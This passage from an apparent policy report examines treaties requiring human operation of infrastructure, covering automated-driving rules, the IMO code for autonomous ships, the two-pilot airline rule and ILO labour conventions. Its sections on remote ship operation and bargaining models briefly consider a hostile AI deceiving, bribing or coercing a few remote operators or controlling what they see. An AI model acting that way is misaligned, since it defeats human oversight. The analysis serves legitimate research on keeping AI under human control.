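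Mutual recognition gives states a reason to share a standard without anyone having to threaten them. Suppose getting a car approved costs $5 million per country and a company sells it in twenty countries. One approval that all twenty accept saves the company $95 million. The saving grows as more countries join, and if a country leaves, its manufacturers may lose their share. Recognition also benefits the states that grant it, because their customers get cheaper cars and their authorities have less to check, whereas the trade bans in Barrett's models hurt the states that impose them.

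The weakness is that every member relies on the other members' regulators. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether a clause on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities in countries that only receive the cars. Britain answered that it would apply only to authorities granting approval. Judging a safety case takes skill, and careless decisions are harder to detect without a numerical pass mark, so companies may have reason to apply to the most lenient authority.

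Governments could attach the same reward to a rule requiring human operation of infrastructure. For example, they might agree to recognise one another's approvals of crane or grid control systems only if the equipment has working manual controls. This would suit equipment that firms sell abroad. It would do less to ensure that anyone trained to use those controls was on duty, because an approval covers the machine, not how a port or power company staffs it.

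### Competition or a safety update?

One explanation for the change is that competition weakened the driver requirement. Some members hinted at leaving because they feared falling behind other countries, and many had already changed their own laws to help automated driving. The countries they feared had fewer constraints. China had no treaty obligation to require drivers, and the United States was bound only by the Geneva text, which it could read loosely. CTV News cites an estimate that robotaxi fleets in the two countries more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. The US Department of Transportation has described its recent work on automated driving as part of "a race with China to out-innovate".

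The other explanation is that governments updated a safety rule after finding another way to meet its purpose. Both conventions were meant to make traffic safer, and the Forum had recognised that automated driving might do that. Governments spent about a decade writing detailed rules to replace the driver requirement, and they kept the competent human driver as the benchmark. Richard Damm, who chaired the group that drafted the rules, said the result was "not a compromise on safety". *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, is more cautious and treats the rules as a beginning that will need refinement.

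Safety probably explains why so few governments objected to the change. If an automated system drives at least as well as a careful person, a convention on road safety gives little reason to require a human driver. Competition better explains the timing. In 2022 members gave themselves permission to allow automated driving, but they agreed on a global safety standard only in 2026. Governments concerned only with safety would more likely have agreed on the standard first.

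The safety explanation is the more worrying of the two for a rule meant to keep AI dependent on people. Governments might restrain competition with trade penalties or rewards, but a rule justified by safety loses its justification once the machine is safer. None of the tests in the 2026 regulations measures whether society could still move its goods if the automated systems turned against it. A convention on ports or grids would need to state explicitly that it exists to keep AI dependent on people. Otherwise, its members could replace human operators in good faith as soon as automation had the lower accident rate. Crew requirements at sea face a similar challenge now that a 2026 code covers autonomous cargo ships.

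Making a treaty's text hard to amend would not be enough to limit automation. The driver clause in the Geneva convention has not changed since 1949, yet the United States, which ratified the convention in 1950, has driverless taxis on its streets.

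## Crew requirements at sea and the code for autonomous ships

Governments have so far required cargo ships to have a human master, although they have agreed that a machine can count as the driver of a car. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, now allows the master to work from an office on land under its code for remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships, adopted in May 2026. The MASS Code, named after "maritime autonomous surface ships", took effect on 1 July as a recommendation, and IMO plans a binding version for 2032.

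### Who decides how many people a ship needs

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) of 1974, the main treaty on ship safety, lets the flag state decide the minimum crew for each ship. Regulation 14 of chapter V requires each government to ensure that ships flying its flag are "sufficiently and efficiently manned". The flag state issues each ship a safe manning document, which lists the posts the owner must fill and the qualifications each post requires.

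IMO's guidance for that decision, resolution A.1047(27) of 2011, mostly lists factors to consider, including the ship's size, engines and cargo, the length of its voyages, how often it calls at port and how much of its equipment is automatic. The shipping company normally proposes a crew, and the flag state accepts or amends the proposal, so two identical ships under different flags can have different minimum crews. Automation could also reduce a ship's crew under these rules long before anyone wrote a code for autonomous ships.

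A second treaty, on the training and watchkeeping of seafarers (known as STCW), comes closer to setting a minimum crew size. It normally entitles each watchkeeper to at least 77 hours of rest a week, which leaves at most 91 hours for work. A ship at sea needs an officer on watch for all 168 hours of the week, so it needs at least two officers. Two officers may work 182 hours between them, which leaves only 14 hours a week for loading, paperwork and everything else.

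Shipowners can register their ships in many different countries, and the registries earn fees from them. Suppose one flag state requires 15 people on a certain type of ship, another accepts 12, and each post costs $60,000 a year to fill. An owner with 20 such ships would save $3.6 million a year by switching to the second flag. This is the same leakage problem as with the two container ports, except that the ships don't have to change their routes. The incentive doesn't prove that governments lower their crew requirements to attract ships, and a lax registry risks having its ships detained by port inspectors. But SOLAS doesn't stop a government from approving a smaller crew than its rivals would, as long as it judges that crew sufficient.

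Under the MASS Code, an autonomous ship's safety certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state should issue another only once it is fully satisfied that the ship complies. An owner therefore can't carry an approval from one registry to the next, but can still apply to a second government if the first refuses.

### A master who may work ashore

IMO published the Code as an annex to its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). According to the Code's preamble, earlier IMO rules assumed a minimum number of people on board. The Code applies to cargo ships on which software, or people ashore, can do jobs that the crew used to do. Ordinary automation doesn't bring a ship under the Code. The size threshold is 500 gross tonnage, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The flag state decides when the existing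 rules are impracticable or insufficient for a ship, so it also decides when to use the Code.

Under the Code, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene. The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre, a place from which people run a ship at a distance. If anyone is on board, the master should be there too. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one may be in charge at a time.

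The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" from its autonomous functions. They should have enough time and information to understand the situation before taking over. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple to use, work immediately and be independent of the system itself, which would matter a great deal if the navigation software failed.

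The Code does not require a person to watch the ship's software all the time. It defines an "agent" as a human or a piece of software that performs or supervises control actions, so one program can steer while another supervises it, as long as a person is ready to step in. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between requiring human oversight and defining autonomous systems as ones that act without human intervention. The two are compatible if the human steps in only when needed, but then that person may have very little to do on most days. Friedman, a scholar of the law of the sea who worked from a late draft, also found it unclear whether people had to run the shore centre at all. The adopted text is clearer, since it defines a remote operator as a qualified person and gives each centre its own manning document.

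The drafters also needed a way around the watchkeeping treaty, STCW, which requires the officer on watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. The MASS Code allows a flag state to treat a remote operations centre as such a location, even if it is hundreds of miles away. This is a legal fiction much like the one in Article 34bis. According to IMO's record of the session, one delegation objected that nobody had enough experience of these centres to decide this yet, but the working group kept the clause.

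The treaty's standards are generally less binding ashore. *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026), from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, notes that flag states "may" consider those standards for jobs at a remote centre. Under other, firmer clauses, remote operators should be at least as well qualified as the treaty requires. A flag state therefore has more discretion over how remote operators keep their watches than over what training they need.

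### A voyage with nobody on board

Suppose a small container ship sails between Port A and Port B with no crew, under the flag of a third country. Its owner runs it from a centre in Port A. Before the first voyage, the owner gives the flag state a summary of how every task is divided between people and software, in normal conditions and in emergencies. The flag state assesses the risks and tests the ship together with the centre. It then issues one safe manning document for the ship and another for the centre. Together these specify whether each post is on board or ashore, and in this case all are ashore.

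On the day of departure, the master checks the voyage plan from a control centre in Port A. The navigation system should not be able to use or change the plan without the master's approval. A qualified operator also keeps the watch from the centre. When the master's shift ends, a second master takes over after having enough time to learn what the ship is doing. Only one place may control the ship at any moment, and displays at the centre and on the ship should show which one.

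If the connection fails during a voyage, the ship enters a "fallback state" that its designers chose in advance, such as anchoring or holding its position. It remains in that state until the control centre reconnects or someone takes control from elsewhere. If intruders get into the centre, a separate mechanism should cut the centre's link to the ship. Control might then pass to the ship itself, but with nobody on board, people would have to be sent out to it.

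When a technician boards at Port B to repair a pump, the Code, read literally, requires the master to be on board as well, so the owner must have a qualified master in Port B or send one there. Port B's inspectors can also board, but the people whose certificates they would want to see are in Port A.

The literal reading causes more trouble if the ship picks up survivors from a sinking yacht. They are people on board, so the master should be with them, but the master is at a desk in Port A. Under the rescue chapter, such survivors should have a way to talk to the centre, but the manning chapter makes no exception for them. IMO will probably have to settle this before it makes the Code binding.

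### Ten ships in one room

A centre can run several ships, but it needs a manning document for each one and a plan for sharing out the watches. Every flag state that issued one of those documents must approve the plan. The Code suggests that a centre approved for one ship may need a new review before it takes on a second. When an emergency alarm sounds for a ship, designated people should be able to take control of that ship until the emergency ends.

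The manning chapter doesn't limit how many ships one master or operator may handle. Trials have been small so far. Japan told the committee that its current project uses four ships and two centres. If the numbers grew, and a centre with four people per shift and three shifts a day ran ten ships that used to carry 15 people each, 12 people would do work that used to take 150 at sea.

This would leave a hostile AI with far fewer people to deceive, bribe or coerce, all in the same building. Cotra's worry about small workforces would apply long before the last operator left. An owner can guard one room more easily than ten ships, which would help against armed intruders but less against a system that controls what the operators see. A sailor who doubts the radar can look out of the window, while a remote operator has only what the ship transmits.

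The operators may also lose the skills they are there to supply. A flag state may accept remote work in place of time at sea when an operator renews a certificate, so a centre could eventually employ certified people who have not handled a ship by hand for a decade.

### Eight years of negotiation

In 2018 three IMO committees, responsible for safety, legal questions and port formalities, began to review which existing rules stood in the way of autonomous ships. The safety committee finished its review in 2021. In 2022 IMO still aimed to have a binding code in force by 2028, but it later postponed that date to 2032. Governments adopted a voluntary code only in May 2026, after a separate meeting in autumn 2025 that dealt largely with the "human element", IMO's term for everything to do with the people involved.

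Some participants at the May session said that people had to remain central, with clear responsibilities and effective oversight in every mode of operation. Others said that the Code should not create unintended regulatory barriers while the technology was still changing. The adopted text includes both aims, one after the other. Delegates put off much of the detail. They postponed a Saudi proposal on how people and automation work together and decided that, for now, the Code needed no separate provisions on which tasks a master may delegate.

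The Cook Islands thought the draft paid too little attention to people. Its delegation asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers affected, especially those from developing countries. The adopted Code covers the welfare and fatigue of the people who still operate ships, but it has no chapter on seafarers who lose their jobs. Other delegations asked for the next stage to take account of the countries that supply seafarers.

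One Sea, an industry association that promotes autonomous shipping, wanted the trial period before the binding code to follow strict deadlines, with standard methods for collecting data. It also asked IMO to identify barriers to adoption. These requests concern how quickly owners can adopt the technology. IMO has a timetable for that, but so far it has no plan for what happens to crews when owners adopt the technology, which was the Cook Islands' question.

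The working group ran out of time to design the trial period, so that task falls to the committee's next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules for 14 to 18 December 2026. Work on the binding version should start in 2028. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the latest date for adopting it and 1 January 2032 for its entry into force. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. IMO's timetables do slip. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that in early December 2026 governments again put off a decision on charging ships for their carbon emissions.

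IMO plans to make the Code binding through a new chapter of SOLAS. Amendments to SOLAS that the committee adopted in May will count as accepted unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage. If the new chapter follows the same procedure, silence will count as consent, as it did for Article 34bis, but the tonnage test will give large ship registries extra power to block it. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage. With one or two other big registries, they could stop a rule on crews that might lose them customers. The Nautical Institute thinks another change from the May session, on ship tracking, could fail the tonnage test because of reservations about it.

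### How much of the human-operation rule is left

The Code is still a human-operation rule in the weaker sense, because a qualified person must be able to take over, but it no longer assumes that this person is on the ship. On paper, the new standard is demanding as protection against accidents, and it costs the industry little at present. Kei (2026), a vice-president at ABS, an American organisation that certifies ships, observes in *MASS Momentum* that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to ones that people supervise or support from a distance. Owners who expect to need shore operators anyway have no reason to oppose a rule that requires them. The rule will be harder to maintain once the software is good enough that the operators look like a waste of money.

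By then the Code may do little to protect them. Its benchmark is the safety expected of a conventional ship, so the requirement for shore operators, like the one for drivers, would be hard to justify if ships without these operators had fewer accidents.

The Code does less to keep a hostile AI dependent on people. An autonomous ship can keep sailing without anyone's labour, so its operators mainly contribute permission and the ability to interrupt the voyage. In Mohseni's bargaining model, the AI's share of output without human help, $\theta$, is already high for such a voyage. People's remaining leverage is closer to $\gamma$, the damage they could do by stopping the ships, and it depends on the override and the data link still working. A crew on board can drop the anchor or shut down the engine by hand. An uncrewed ship still depends on people physically, but mostly in port, where they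 repair the machinery, so automating ports would matter more than before.

A stricter rule could fit into the existing text. The Code bars owners from giving remote operators any task that the flag state has decided someone must do on board. A flag state could use that clause to require, for example, that someone on board restart the engines after an emergency stop. Its shipowners could then move to another flag, so the requirement would work better in the binding version, perhaps with a limit on the number of ships per operator. The aim of avoiding barriers to new technology need not prevent this, since it refers only to unintended barriers.

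Ports could act sooner than flag states. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country can't impose its own crew requirements on foreign ships passing through its waters, unless it is applying generally accepted international rules, but it can set conditions for entering its ports. A group of important ports could refuse ships that have no master on board, even if the flag state allowed them. IMO's resolution, however, urges governments to make it easier for autonomous ships to operate once they are satisfied that the ships comply with the Code.

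The Code exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. SOLAS has a similar exemption for warships, so the drafters weren't making a special concession to navies. But in the ten-state example, military advantage is the kind of gain that most damages a treaty, and the exemption means the Code doesn't limit it. A navy could run a fleet of uncrewed supply ships with no human master without breaching the Code.

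## The two-pilot rule in airline cockpits

Every large airliner still flies with at least two pilots. Manufacturers would like to let one of them sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone for hours at a time. In 2022 European governments asked for international rules that would allow this. But a study for the European Union's regulator couldn't show that the practice would be safe enough, and work on the rules is on hold.

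### Where the requirement comes from

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, leaves technical standards, including the number of pilots, to annexes that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts and revises. Annex 6, on operating aircraft, mostly refers to each aircraft's flight manual for the minimum crew. It also forbids commercial flights with a lone pilot at night or on instruments, except in small propeller aircraft with at most nine passenger seats. Airliners nearly always fly on instruments, so they need a second pilot.

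When an aviation authority certifies a design, it decides how many people are needed to fly the aircraft safely, and the flight manual lists that number. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified some older Cessna Citation private jets for two pilots but let owners fly them alone under an exemption. It recently withdrew the exemption after 40 years, affecting about 1,250 jets (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). It cited safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later, the agency was open to restoring solo flying if owners could show equivalent safety, perhaps through extra training and changes to the aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

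National and European operating rules are more explicit. American rules require at least two pilots on scheduled airline flights. European Union rules require two pilots at the controls on any commercial flight in a jet, or in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which writes most of the Union's aviation rules.

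Even these rules let one pilot fly alone for short periods, such as while the other goes to the toilet. European guidance also lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The manufacturers' proposal would have pilots routinely fly alone for longer periods.

### What a state risks by going alone

ICAO can't force a government to follow its standards. Under Article 38 of the convention, a state whose rules differ from a standard must notify ICAO, which tells the other members. A government could therefore file a difference and let its airlines fly with one pilot at the controls.

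Other states could turn those flights away, because they have to recognise a foreign airline's certificate only if the rules behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's. In the *Report of the Technical Commission* (2025), ICAO's Assembly, where all members meet, urges states to make sure that every foreign airline flying in gets adequate oversight at home, and to act if it doesn't.

States do act on such doubts. In 2020 the European Union barred Pakistan International Airlines after Pakistan's aviation minister said that many of the country's pilots had dubious licences. The ban lasted more than four years. The United States grades whole countries on their safety oversight, and airlines from a country that fails can't add new routes to the United States.

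Other countries' consent matters more for the two-pilot rule than for the road driver requirement, which a government could relax at home on its own. Letting a pilot sleep during the cruise saves money mainly on long flights, where airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the others can rest. Most of those flights cross borders, so one government's permission is of little use to an airline if the country at the other end refuses.

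### One pilot awake

Airbus and the French business-jet maker Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of extended minimum-crew operations, according to Travel Tomorrow. AviTrader (2023) named the Airbus A350 as suitable and Boeing's 787 and 777X as potentially suitable. Both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing.

Suppose a flight lasts twelve hours and both pilots are at the controls for the first and last hour. EASA's study assumed solo shifts of 150 minutes, so the pilots would split the ten hours in between into four shifts. Each pilot would get two breaks of two and a half hours, including time to wake up and hear what had happened. The airline could then staff the flight with two pilots instead of the three it uses now.

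At ICAO's 2022 Assembly, the EU's members and 17 other European states asked for the "necessary enablers" to introduce flights with one pilot at the controls worldwide. In their paper, *An Approach to New Operational Concepts Involving Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single-Pilot Operations*, they asked ICAO to review five annexes, covering licensing, operations, aircraft design, air traffic services and safety management. Such flights would have to be at least as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. The governments acknowledged that the industry partly wanted to cut costs, but doubted that the savings would be large, since a pilot who flies alone needs more skill and more support from the ground. They also described letting one pilot fly alone during cruise as a step towards flights with only one pilot on board.

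In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2022), Costa Rica and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, put the opposing case to the same Assembly. They questioned whether ICAO should spend anything on the idea before there was independent public evidence for it.

### What the study tested

EASA had already commissioned research, which began in late 2022 under the Dutch and German aerospace centres. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how the researchers listed what a two-pilot crew does in about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak or a hijacking, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier studies, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and waking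 up, and the other, in an A350 simulator, tested normal flight and equipment failures.

Incapacitation was the hardest problem. If the only pilot awake collapses, someone or something has to detect it and wake the other. In an older simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. If cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as with a fellow pilot in the simulation. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

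Fatigue is a problem for the proposal, which its supporters present as a way to give pilots more rest. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo shift, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The work was not demanding, and the pilots were bored.

A pilot who has just woken up may also think badly for up to 35 minutes, an effect called sleep inertia. The trial procedure required the pilot to wait before helping, but most participants in the A350 experiment found this hard to do in an emergency. Some emergencies leave no time to wait. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

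Not all the experimental results counted against the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo shift as they did in normal flight. But few crews took part, and the second pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

With one pilot asleep, nobody checks the other's decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one solo pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. A solo pilot may also need the toilet, since the shift is longer than the roughly two hours that healthy pilots go between visits on average.

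The researchers concluded in June 2025 that they could not demonstrate equivalent safety. EASA adopted the finding, but noted that it applied to today's cockpits and that the research had limits. A better cockpit might therefore pass. Manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they were developing, so for several hazards the researchers could only describe what such a system would have to do.

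Rutten and colleagues also expected no economic benefit unless regulators extended the hours that two pilots may work, and saw no sign that regulators planned to. Doing without the third pilot in the example above would therefore require a second rule change, which pilots would probably resist just as hard.

### From solo flying to smart cockpits

EASA had begun to back away from reduced-crew operations before the study ended. In January 2025 it postponed its decision on them from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). It also changed the aim of its rulemaking from solo cruising to "smart cockpits", which would lighten pilots' work and monitor their alertness. Airlines would first use this equipment with two pilots, and EASA would consider smaller crews only if the equipment worked well. According to the consultancy Baines Simmons,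 the agency's director, Florian Guillermet, told a conference that "the human will be at the centre of aviation for decades". EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists even the smart-cockpit task as on hold.

EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (May 2026) recommends that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit throughout a flight. EASA first recommended this in 2015, after a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the plane, but in 2016 it left the choice to airlines. It reinstated the recommendation partly because of a 2024 Lufthansa flight on which the co-pilot fell unconscious while the captain was in the toilet. The United States, China and Japan already require two people in the cockpit.

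The recommendation isn't binding, and the second person can be a flight attendant, who could open the door and raise the alarm but not fly the aircraft. An airline can also avoid the procedure if it convinces its national authority that its own arrangements are equally safe.

### The pilots' campaign

Pilot unions started a joint campaign, "Safety Starts with 2", in June 2023. It brings together IFALPA, the European Cockpit Association and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main North American union. The unions have briefed regulators, joined technical working groups and lobbied legislators. According to ALPA's own account in *RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), 190 members of the US House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard. ALPA also got language into a spending bill against using federal money to promote smaller airline crews.

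Airbus responds that new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better during the cruise. Francis quotes an ALPA lawyer as saying that the company also presents the single-pilot A350 as a remedy for fatigue in countries with weak rest rules. The union replies that those countries should improve their rules.

At ICAO's next Assembly, in autumn 2025, the unions cited the European study to support their position in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a joint paper by the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA). Nobody submitted a paper in favour of smaller crews. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, credited the pilots' preparation. Their lobbying may well have helped, especially in Washington, but European governments had another good reason to stay quiet, because their own regulator's study had failed to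 support smaller crews three months earlier.

The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) formally joined the campaign in December 2026, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Pilots have jobs to protect, which is a reason to check their safety claims, though the study supports several of them. ALPA has promised to oppose smaller crews in any form and under any name, so better evidence may not change its position.

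### Why the rule has held

The burden of proof probably mattered most. Much of the study was inconclusive because the new cockpit systems were unfinished or secret. Since manufacturers had to show that solo flying was as safe, each gap in the evidence counted against them. If the unions had needed to prove it was dangerous, the same gaps would have helped the manufacturers, who could have cited the engine-fire result.

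Passengers also have influence because they can choose another airline. The European governments warned in 2022 that anyone can understand a cut from two pilots to one, unlike most changes to safety standards. Suppose dropping the third pilot saves $3,600 on a flight with 300 passengers, or $12 each. The airline loses that saving if six passengers who would have paid $600 each book with a rival instead. Electricity customers rarely know who is in the control room and usually can't switch grids, so a rule for power stations would have less of this support.

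Only a few regulators have to keep the rule for it to survive. EASA certifies Airbus's aircraft and the FAA certifies Boeing's, and an airline that flies between Europe and America needs both regulators to accept its crews. Cooperation is also easier to sustain in small groups in Barrett's models. Refusing a foreign airline's flights costs a large market much less than a general trade ban would, so the threat is believable. And no government seems to have treated the second pilot as a disadvantage in competing with a rival power, as some did with the driver. But relying on so few regulators also makes the rule vulnerable, because if EASA and the FAA both accepted solo cruising, most other authorities would probably follow.

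They might accept it once the equipment is good enough, because cockpit crews have been cut before when a smaller crew was judged to be as safe. In the 1950s a long-haul crew could include a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. The engineer was the last of these three to go. In 1981 an American presidential task force found that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets, and ALPA, which had fought for a third crew member, accepted the result.

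The evidence for reducing the crew from two pilots to one may be one-sided because, as the European governments noted in 2022, there are statistics on accidents that pilots cause but little data on accidents they prevent. EASA's plan to try smart cockpits with two pilots first is cautious, but it will also give manufacturers the operating record they would need to argue for removing one pilot.

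## Labour conventions and the inspection of foreign ships in port

Unions and employers vote alongside governments at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for working conditions, whereas only governments had a vote when pilots' unions defended the second pilot at ICAO. Safer machines also don't automatically undermine the purpose of ILO conventions, which is to protect workers, because losing a job harms workers just as much when the accident rate has fallen.

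The ILO's closest attempt to govern automation, a 1973 convention on dock work, did little to slow it. A later convention on seafarers doesn't deal with automation but is much easier to enforce, because port inspectors can stop a ship from sailing.

### From a vote in Geneva to a commission of inquiry

Each member country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's annual conference. They vote individually, so a workers' delegate can support a convention that their own government opposes. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* requires two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a convention. Governments must then put it before the national authority that could act on it, usually parliament, which is free to reject it.

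A state that ratifies a convention must report on what it has done to apply it. The ILO's constitution calls for annual reports, but the *Glossary* from ITCILO, the ILO's training centre, says the ILO now asks for them every three years on its most important conventions and every six years on technical ones. A committee of 20 jurists reads the reports, sends minor questions to the government privately and publishes serious criticism. Its opinions aren't binding, though national courts and legislators sometimes adopt them. Some governments also have to explain themselves in front of employers and unions at the annual conference.

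A union that thinks its government is breaking a convention can ask the ILO's executive board, the Governing Body, to examine the matter. A stronger step is a formal complaint, which any conference delegate or another state that has ratified the same convention can file. The Governing Body can then appoint a commission of inquiry with three independent members. The commission establishes the facts, recommends remedies and sets a deadline. The government has three months to accept the recommendations or say whether it will take the case to the International Court of Justice.

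Suppose a country has ratified a technical convention requiring operators in grid control rooms, and then lets its power company dismiss them. Its next regular report might be five years away. The operators' union would notice much sooner and could complain, which is an advantage over treaties that rely on governments to report one another. But even after a complaint, the ILO could not reinstate the operators.

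### Article 33

If a government ignores a commission of inquiry, Article 33 of the ILO constitution lets the Governing Body recommend to the conference any action it considers "wise and expedient to secure compliance". Bart (2026), writing for a Belarusian union group in exile, reports in *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo* that the ILO has used the article three times in more than a century. Two of those cases concerned Myanmar.

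The ILO first used Article 33 in 2000, over forced labour in Myanmar. The conference decided to discuss the country at special sittings and recommended that governments, employers and unions review their relations with it. Myanmar's military government banned forced labour that year, and in 2007 it accepted a system through which victims could complain to an ILO officer. MaClean (2012), in *Lawfare and impunity in Burma since the 2000 ban on forced labour*, credits ILO pressure with both steps, despite the government's intransigence. A nominally civilian government took over in 2011, and the conference lifted its last restrictions in June 2013, according to the ILO's *102nd International Labour Conference* (2013). This is the best case for Article 33, but Myanmar was also under Western sanctions during those years, so the changes can't be credited to the ILO alone.

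Myanmar's army seized power again in 2021, and four years later the ILO invoked Article 33 over forced labour and the persecution of unions. The conference adopted the resolution by consensus on 5 June 2025, although China, Russia, Belarus and Laos objected, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025). The next day Myanmar's labour ministry said the decision would not affect any businesses, according to Eleven Media's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025). By March 2026 the authorities had released three prominent trade unionists and nine other labour activists, but were still deliberately ignoring the commission's recommendations, according to the European Union's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026).

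Belarus has conceded even less. In July 2004 a commission of inquiry made 12 recommendations on the freedom to form unions and gave the government until June 2005 to carry them out, but it carried out none. The ILO could not impose a financial penalty, but the European Union could, and from 21 June 2007 it withdrew the reduced tariffs that Belarus had received as a developing economy. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Council Regulation (EC) No 1933/2006* (2007) cites the ILO's findings as grounds. The penalty came more than four years after unions had asked for the investigation in January 2003. Kryvoi (2015), in *Why European Union Trade Sanctions Do Not Work*, counted only one earlier case in which the EU had used these preferences to enforce labour standards, against Myanmar in 1997.

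The ILO invoked Article 33 against Belarus in June 2023, almost 19 years after the commission reported. The ILO's *Follow-up to the resolution concerning the measures recommended by the Governing Body* (2025) records a "total lack of progress". The only member state whose measures it lists is Thailand, which promised not to send refugees back into danger and said that no Belarusian had applied for protection there. A year later the Governing Body again asked Belarus to cooperate, by 40 votes to two with eight abstentions. Salidarnast's *The ILO Governing Body calls on Belarus to cooperate* reports that the government refused to recognise the ILO's special envoy and was still detaining 20 members of independent unions.

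Fulcrum's *The International Labour Organisation Has New Options to Push Myanmar's Regime* (2025) points out that Article 33 neither mentions nor requires sanctions, so its force depends on what other governments choose to do. They have reasons to hold back. Myanmar's regime takes a share of most exports through its control of foreign currency, but an embargo on rice would also ruin the farmers who grow it. The governments targeted under Article 33 had locked up trade unionists. A government that quietly cut night-shift staff at its power stations would attract much less attention, and it could avoid the procedure altogether by not ratifying the relevant convention.

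### What the dock work convention asked for

Before containers, gangs of dockworkers carried sacks, crates and barrels on and off ships by hand. With containers, a crane and a much smaller team could do the work in a fraction of the time. The preamble to the ILO's *C137 Dock Work Convention, 1973* names the new methods, including "the increase of mechanisation and automation". The convention took effect in July 1975.

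Convention No. 137 covers people who are regularly available for dock work and depend on it for their main income. Each country defines dock work in its national law, after consulting employers and unions and taking account of new cargo-handling methods, according to the English text in the Government of Sweden's *Konvention nr 137 om de sociala återverkningarna av nya lasthanteringsmetoder i hamnar* (1974). A government might therefore include or exclude someone who steers a crane from an office.

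States that ratify must encourage permanent or regular jobs for dockworkers where practicable, and assure them a minimum amount of work or income. They must keep registers of dockworkers. The text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1974), gives registered workers priority for dock work and requires authorities to review the size of the register periodically to suit the port's needs. If the register has to shrink, there must be measures to prevent or minimise harm to dockworkers.

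Suppose a port with 1,000 registered dockworkers installs automatic cranes and needs only 200. The port may cut the register to 200 if it reduces the harm to those who lose their jobs, for example with retraining or early retirement. The remaining workers have first claim on the remaining jobs. If the next generation of cranes needs no workers, that priority no longer helps them, but the port has still complied. The convention aims to share the losses from automation fairly, which a port can do with money. A human-operation rule aims to limit the port's dependence on its software, which paying off the last operator would not reduce.

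About two dozen states ratified the convention, including France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Brazil and Australia. The United States, China, Britain and Germany never did. The Netherlands ratified it in the 1970s and later withdrew. The country was still bound by it in 1993, when Rotterdam opened the world's first automated container terminal, where driverless vehicles carried containers between the quay and the stacks. This is strong evidence that the convention didn't restrict automation.

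The ILO convention on dock work may have helped displaced workers, but its effect is hard to isolate because countries that hadn't ratified it had similar schemes. Britain, for example, kept a register of dockworkers with strong job protection until 1989. Ratification also didn't always protect a national scheme. Spain, which had ratified the convention, required cargo-handling firms to join a local labour pool and hire its dockworkers first. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU rules on the freedom to set up a business. Spain changed its law in 2017, and the court fined it €3 million for taking so long. Spain could obey EU law without breaking the ILO convention, which allowed several ways of giving dockworkers priority, but only EU law exposed it to a fine.

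### The 2026 convention on platform work

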